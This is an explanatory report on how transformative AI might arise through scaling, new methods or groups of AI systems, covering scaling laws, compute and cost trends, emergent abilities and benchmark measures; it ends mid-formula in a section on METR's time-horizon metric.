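# Three paths to transformative AI: steady scaling, new methods, and groups of AI systems

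## What the three paths are

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could come about in three main ways. Developers could scale up today's method with more computing power, more data and larger models. Researchers could find a new method that gets far more out of the same computing power. Or many AI systems could work together to achieve what none of them can alone. All three can happen at once, so it is useful to ask how much each path contributed to any given advance.

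### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. That comparison leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI systems can fill all the necessary roles of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that they can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of hiring people. The third is that a technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is powerful enough to drive the transition.

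*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a simpler test for the economic side of transformative AI, from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps on its own toward a goal, does a job, and it passes if the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. By this test, transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

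According to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who encounter the definition of transformative AI take it to mean a smaller change than it does, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) therefore distinguishes levels of transformation, and puts the business changes that consultants were then describing far below the level of the industrial revolution.

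Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses the term in a similar way. Fletcher and Khan compare three other definitions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google asks for AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks, so a system could easily meet Google's definition without meeting Microsoft's.

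This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. There was a similar argument in 2023 over a paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what that model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

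Some of the confusion comes from treating two scales as one, which Musser identifies in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* as generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models could barely make a coherent argument, yet people could ask them about almost anything.

Superintelligence ranks high on both scales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring the system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays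 the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it does nothing else. Systems above the threshold could still become much more capable. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

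AGI and superintelligence are thus defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effects, a distinction made explicitly in the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry. Either can occur without the other. Open Philanthropy gives the example of AI that reads scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but is poor at much else. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise distinguishes human-level capability from transformative impact, and a forecast of one can be badly wrong as a forecast of the other.

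### A picture of each path

**Scaling** means adding compute, data or model size while keeping the method largely the same. For example, a company might reuse the same recipe each year with four times the compute, which would multiply the compute by 256 after four years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, predict how far the error will fall.

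**A new method** changes what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Today's systems mostly start as large networks called transformers, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then tune them for particular behaviour and let them reason at length before answering. Joscha Bach, a long-standing AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, envisions a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less, and still learns and reasons much better. A laboratory that learned to build one could do a great deal with the data centres it already owns. That would be a paradigm shift, which replaces a core part of how developers build or train AI. Genewein and colleagues would usually class longer memory, or the ability to keep learning after release, as an evolution of current methods, though the border between an evolution and a paradigm shift is a matter of judgement.

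**Groups of AI systems** could produce the gains even if no individual system improved. For example, thousands of copies of one model could run a company with no human staff, writing software, testing it and selling it. The copy in charge could talk to every worker directly, so the company would need few layers of management. Alternatively, agents could bid for tasks in a market with nobody in charge. A larger group also uses more compute, so separating this path from scaling requires comparing the group with its best single member when that member gets the same total compute.

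### The source of the gains and the shape of the curve

The three paths differ in where gains come from: more inputs, a new method or better organisation. Whether capability rises smoothly or jumps is a separate question, but people often confuse the two because scaling sounds gradual and a breakthrough sounds sudden.

To keep them apart it helps to have a measure of suddenness. The research group AI Impacts supplies one in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated substantially in 2020. A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress at the old rate that arrive at once:

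size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a technology measured 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now measures 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the old trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

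Jumps in technology have had very different causes. The steamship *Great Eastern* came mainly from a decision to build much bigger, and it put ship size about 400 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons relied on new physics and put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend.

New methods have also arrived without any such break. Telecommunications went from telegraph wires to optical fibre between 1840 and 2015, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the product of bandwidth and distance. It also found none for AlexNet, the neural network that cut error rates in a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, but the evidence is thin because there were only two earlier years of contest data. The ratings of the best chess programs show no such jump from 1984 to 2018.

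AI as a whole is an even clearer example of new methods contributing to a smooth curve. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Each year, hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending grows about 2.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 percent of the growth, mostly through many small changes that add up. Few of these changes would count as a paradigm shift, but they are still new methods, so bigger data centres explain only part of the smooth curve.

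Better organisation of AI agents can also bring either gradual or sudden gains. If agents are searching a large archive, each extra agent gets through a few more documents. If they are running a business that needs a competent agent at every stage, output may stay at zero until an agent fills the last role.

The size of a jump depends as much on how progress is measured as on the technology. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years before 1919, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole way without stopping. On one measure, the speed of a military payload, the record then jumped by 351 years of expected progress. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ship size was expected to grow exponentially. If one thinks it was already growing hyperbolically, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

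These cases also don't give a reliable base rate. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of them. It also found ten events that produced a robust jump of at least a century. But it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figures are at best a loose upper bound.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project that suddenly used ten thousand times as much as anyone before it would be only about four years ahead of trend. Under this definition, that is too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity, although the resulting system might be startling. Progress can therefore be both continuous and fast, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also points out. It cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. Google DeepMind's safety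 plan of April 2025, as Import AI (2025) summarised it, assumes no massive jumps from one system to the next, but also that AI may automate AI research and speed everything up.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes similar confusion because researchers use it for two things. An emergent ability is a skill that is absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones. This is partly a claim about the shape of the performance curve, which can depend on how the test is scored. If a problem needs ten correct steps and only a right final answer earns credit, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand. At 95 percent per step, it will solve about 60 percent of them, so steady improvement in the steps can look like a skill appearing suddenly.

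In the study of groups, an emergent property is a property that the group has but its members lack. A market price is an example, since no single trader sets it. Such a property may well build up gradually as the group grows. Genewein and colleagues use the word in this sense when they discuss superintelligence emerging from a collective, and in a different sense when they ask whether bigger models will show new capabilities.

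### From Bostrom's three forms to four pathways

A division into three goes back at least to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguished three forms a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as human thought is beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom's fuller definition, given on the EA Forum, a discussion site, requires their combined performance to vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.

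The forms suit different tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel may be only a little quicker than one. A collective does best on tasks that split into parts, and it can improve by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others and so do the same tasks.

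Bostrom was classifying finished systems, however, while the three paths are ways of building them. Collective superintelligence closely matches the group path. Speed superintelligence mostly comes from more or better hardware. Quality superintelligence fits no single path, since it might come from a much larger model or a new kind of learning.

*From AGI to ASI*, which first appeared in June 2026, lists four pathways to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and gives a main uncertainty for each.

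| Pathway in Genewein and colleagues | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Scaling compute, models and data | How added scale turns into capability: smoothly or in spikes, with new abilities or with diminishing returns |
| Algorithmic paradigm shift | Technological progress is highly unpredictable, and a new method may bring bottlenecks of its own |
| Superintelligence through group agents | It could come from deliberate orchestration or from self-organisation under market and evolutionary pressure, and researchers understand emergence in such systems poorly |
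| Recursive improvement | No precedent exists for fitting a forecast; capabilities could explode, taper off quickly or do something in between |

Scaling is the only one of the four with a historical record to extrapolate from. This makes it the easiest to forecast, but doesn't mean it will matter most. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several pathways at once, with gains on one boosting the others, and they think researchers may put more effort into new paradigms if scaling reaches a limit.

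Their fourth pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI. It is easier to understand as a link between the other three than as a separate source of gains, because an automated researcher still has to find a better method, make more compute or data available, or organise the work of many systems more effectively.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also start from AGI and ask what comes next. The same three sources of gains operate before AGI, though their balance may be different there. They report a relatively broad consensus that current methods need additions to reach human-level AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's announcement that AGI has arrived.

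## How more compute and data become more capability

Scaling has the longest record of the three paths, and most of that record rests on a single measurement. A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, and researchers call its error on this task the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss on that token is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. If it gives the correct token a probability of one, the loss is zero. The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and a scaling law is a formula that describes this decline.

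### Fitting a scaling law

Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. They can then use the curve to estimate the loss of a model that would be too expensive to train more than once.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss L follows a power law in training compute C, so that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage:

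L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, and the formula assumes that developers divide the compute sensibly between model size and the amount of training text. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

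Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible error, which even an ideal predictor would have because a writer could continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for limited training text, which shrinks as D grows. E and the other constants come from the fit.

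For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Kaplan's team favored larger models even though, in their own fits, the loss fell slightly faster with data than with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Hoffmann's team traced part of the difference between the recommendations to the earlier team's training schedule, which was the same for every model and made short runs perform worse than they could have.

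"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tests its advice on model size and data by comparing two DeepMind models trained with the same compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher, and it was cheaper to run. The gain came from using the same compute better, so even this classic scaling result is partly about method.

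*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is therefore better at predicting the loss of the next model than of one several generations away.

### What ten times the compute buys

If the reducible error (the part above E) shrinks with compute at Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, then ten times the compute would multiply it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

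| Compute multiplied by | Reducible error left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Using the 11 percent figure this way is somewhat pessimistic. Kaplan's formula has no term for irreducible loss, so the 11 percent applies to the whole loss. If 1.7 of a loss of 3.0 is irreducible, an 11 percent fall to 2.67 cuts the reducible part by a quarter.

Either way, the returns diminish steeply. Developers still pay to scale up, partly because a small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about a hundred times more compute, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). At an exponent of 0.05, each step removed only about a fifth of the reducible error, yet GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-2. The formula predicts the loss, but not how the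 loss relates to particular skills.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that all forms of compute scaling need exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains, and that this growth can't go on forever. He adds that it may be hiding basic weaknesses in how the models learn.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so forecasters track effective compute as well as physical compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. In their estimate, algorithms contribute a factor of 3, hardware 1.5 and spending 2.5. Hardware and spending together give 3.75-fold growth, which is close to the observed growth of the largest training runs.

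In the worked example, a millionfold increase in compute takes ten years if compute grows fourfold a year, but six years if it grows tenfold.

The algorithmic factor is the hardest to estimate. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of sixfold a year, and they consider tenfold growth in effective compute to be at the low end of published figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That rate is based on the falling price of running models, but according to the paper it agrees fairly well with estimates from training. If hardware and spending grow as before, the interval implies that effective compute grows between 6-fold and 25-fold a year. Over a decade, that would multiply effective compute by about 40 million at the low end and about 100 trillion at the high end.

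Spending has recently grown more than 2.5-fold a year, at least at the leading companies. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training runs may not be growing as quickly.

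### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now have two other major uses for compute. The first is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The second is test-time compute, which a trained model uses while working on a problem, for example to reason longer before it answers.

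Ord compared test-time compute with RL compute using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing test-time compute roughly a hundredfold raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL slope is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent by RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's training curve for the next model, o3, roughly fits this, with a 10,000-fold increase in compute raising the score from 26 to 88 percent.

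Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, about one GPT generation, gives the same gain as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. By his rule, matching that gain with RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

RL could nevertheless be scaled up at first with little effect on total training compute, because it started from almost nothing. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of about 9%. Once RL also uses 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading laboratories were close to that point, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, they could no longer scale RL without greatly increasing total training compute.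 That would leave mostly test-time compute to scale, which a company has to supply again every time somebody uses the model.

In a second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord estimated what AI agents cost to do work that takes a skilled human an hour. A software engineer cost about $120 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents at its cheapest, but about $13 near the longest tasks it could manage. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's o3 were $40 and $350. Each model eventually stopped benefiting from extra compute. Ord warned that the OpenAI prices might be several times too high and that the sample was small, so the exact comparison with human wages deserves little weight.

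Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which is expensive at first. But it replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens of output to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer one needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Developers can lower the cost by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, training models to reason more concisely, and running them on better chips.

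Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts contained few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. A better RL algorithm can also change the slope, which more than doubled in one study at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI concedes that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

On costs, the two sides are partly talking about different prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both with data from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI argued, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as Ord feared.

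The same study gives a rare estimate of how much progress came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending mattered much less for competition mathematics and software engineering, possibly because RL had improved the models in those areas without making each answer more expensive.

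Ord's forecast about RL has held up less well. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which include a lot of RL, have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute. Ord expected the gains that take little compute to run out at roughly this point. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found in October 2026 that pre-training, RL, test-time compute and the software that turns models into agents had all kept working. Better RL methods may explain more of the progress than extra RL compute, and public data can't separate the two. Ord's arithmetic still holds, because once RL is the largest part of training, increasing it tenfold means increasing total training compute nearly tenfold. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he expected laboratories to return to more pre-training and settle on a mixture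 of pre-training, RL and test-time compute.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The latest figures show prices falling even faster than Epoch AI suggested in its reply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold per year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold per year for game-based puzzles.

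Not all of this price decline comes from technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can run them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. Competition also pushes prices down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price customers paid had fallen 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic since the start of August, far too quickly for new chips to explain.

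Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as time passes. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The slower rate is close to what cheaper hardware and better algorithms would produce without competition (1.5 × 3 = 4.5), so it is probably safer to extrapolate.

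Genewein and colleagues calculate that if gains of even fourfold a year continued, a task needing $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Thousands of people could then afford to do routinely what takes one very expensive AI run today.

### Whether scaling is enough

The best-known case for relying on compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the RL researcher Richard Sutton. It argues that AI researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, only to be beaten by general methods that made better use of growing compute. Genewein and colleagues explain the underlying argument by describing learning as a search through possible models of the world and planning as a search through possible futures. If intelligence is mostly search, more compute allows more search and so produces more intelligence. Epoch AI's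 *AI in 2030* also calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, but treats algorithms and data as important too.

Brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining nearly 3,000 trillion lines of play. Each further move multiplies the work by 35. A program that can recognise the three most promising moves in each position needs to examine fewer than 60,000 lines to look equally far ahead. With the compute of the brute-force program, it could look 32 moves ahead. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the breakthroughs to good prior assumptions of this kind, along with shortcuts for judging a position without playing it out.

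A weaker form of Sutton's argument still holds despite this. Systems can learn their assumptions instead of getting them from a programmer, and learning them takes compute. But someone still has to find a learning method that turns compute into good assumptions, and the scaling laws only describe how well one such method performs as it is scaled up.

Genewein and colleagues also offer an argument for scaling that doesn't depend on individual models getting smarter. Suppose developers had a human-level system and could run millions or billions of copies, each working much faster than a person. It is hard to believe that the copies together would fall short of superintelligence, although organising them is a separate problem. If that is right, the main question about scaling is how long it can continue.

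### Data, chips, energy and money

Data is the limit that follows most directly from the scaling law. If D stops growing, the term B / D^β stops shrinking and raises the minimum loss, however large the model becomes. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Video and audio would extend the supply for a while.

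The main response to a shortage of data is to use compute to generate more. Models trained on their own raw output can stagnate or get worse. They do better when a system first improves that output, for instance by searching for better answers and keeping only the good ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from its own games this way and reached superhuman strength at chess. Simulated environments and reinforcement learning tasks also yield more data as compute grows. Generating data works best where a computer can check the result, and it is less clear how well it works for tasks that need judgement or taste.

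Chip communication is a less familiar problem. Large models run on many chips at once, and each chip must fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with the others. As models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating with it, which leaves faster processors idle. Developers can reduce the load with "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a large model for each token, and manufacturers seem to be improving memory and the links between chips. By an Epoch AI index of hardware performance that accounts for memory and communication, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index covers only running models, though, and slow data movement may still hold back the training of very large ones.

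Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Getting that much power to one place and building the site is harder than paying for the electricity. In posts collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the earlier trend. More efficient chips and algorithms get more out of each gigawatt, and companies are building new power plants and sites on a large scale.

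The fourth problem is money, which is also needed to solve the other three. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its late-2026 rate of about $40 billion a year, it would exceed $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029. Spending that much is possible only if AI earns enormous revenue, and Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to estimate the returns and how far they would fund more compute. Money could become a major bottleneck if progress comes only from scale. But if spending stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year.

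## How smooth progress has been so far

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but the abilities people want from a model, such as fixing bugs, writing proofs or finishing reports, can go from useless to reliable within one or two model generations. Some of this suddenness comes from the models and some from how people score them, and simple arithmetic helps to separate the two.

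### How steady gains can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps |
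| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy per step rises by only 19 percentage points, but the success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to about 80%.

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete 50% of the time. If developers cut the error rate by the same percentage every year, that length grows exponentially without any single breakthrough.

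Real tasks are messier because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, and some steps are much harder than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were independent slips, the agent would have had mixed results on almost all the tasks. So a model often either knows how to do something or doesn't, and that knowledge could arrive abruptly even while the average success rate over many tasks rises steadily.

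### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They recognised that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on simple classification tasks.

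A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explained most of these sudden jumps. They scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. The ability appeared suddenly when only a fully correct answer counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement when they counted how many digits were wrong. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no partial credit. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

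Work from 2025 added two more explanations for sudden jumps in ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave different models the same extra training on the kind of question in the test. The jumps faded as this training continued, so some small models had probably been failing because the format was unfamiliar. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each training run either learned the skill or missed it, and larger networks were more likely to learn it. A developer who trains only one model of each size would see a jump, even though the probability of learning the skill rises smoothly with size.

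This weakens the original claim, but changing the metric doesn't change what a user gets. A shop that needs correct totals can't use a model that only gets most of the digits right. In a review of capability metrics, METR notes that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. A metric with partial credit is better than a strict one for anticipating an ability, but worse for telling when it has become useful. Ordinary scaling can produce a sudden jump on a strict metric, so such a jump is weak evidence that someone has found a new method.

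### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. No model needs to take every test, just as two chess players who have never met can be compared through the opponents they share.

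The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent. If α = 4, a model 0.55 units below the benchmark's difficulty would score about 10 percent, and one 0.55 units above it would score about 90 percent.

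Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, the best score in the example would go from 10 to 90 percent in two years, with the fastest gains in the middle. Steady growth in capability is enough to explain why benchmarks seem impossible for a while and then trivial.

The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the nearly straight trend wasn't built in. But the trend does depend on the assumed S-curve and on treating capability as one number. Benchmark scores are better for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. Ho and colleagues also found some specialisation, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images.

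When the trend is allowed to change slope once, the best fit puts the change in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the twofold change set as the threshold for an acceleration. The test also gives many false alarms, detecting an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The timing is suggestive, however, because the change came a few months before the first reasoning models, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

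Even if the acceleration is real, it is far from a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be about 3.5 units, while the total gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units.

### How much of the trend comes from better algorithms

The same scale gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues model capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With that value, b had risen by 0.297 units a year among the best models. Developers could therefore reach a given capability with exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times less training compute each year.

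By this estimate, better algorithms account for 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained each year, a little over half. To produce the remaining 0.253 units, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. That is close to the fourfold growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs, so the two parts of the estimate are reasonably consistent.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Llama 1 and Llama 2 give about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The calculation also counts anything that raises scores without adding training compute as a better algorithm. That includes better data and longer reasoning at test time, so some of the measured "algorithmic" progress may be compute that developers use elsewhere.

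### METR's time horizon

A capability score of 2.65 is hard to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more intuitive measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success p to the human time t:

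log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

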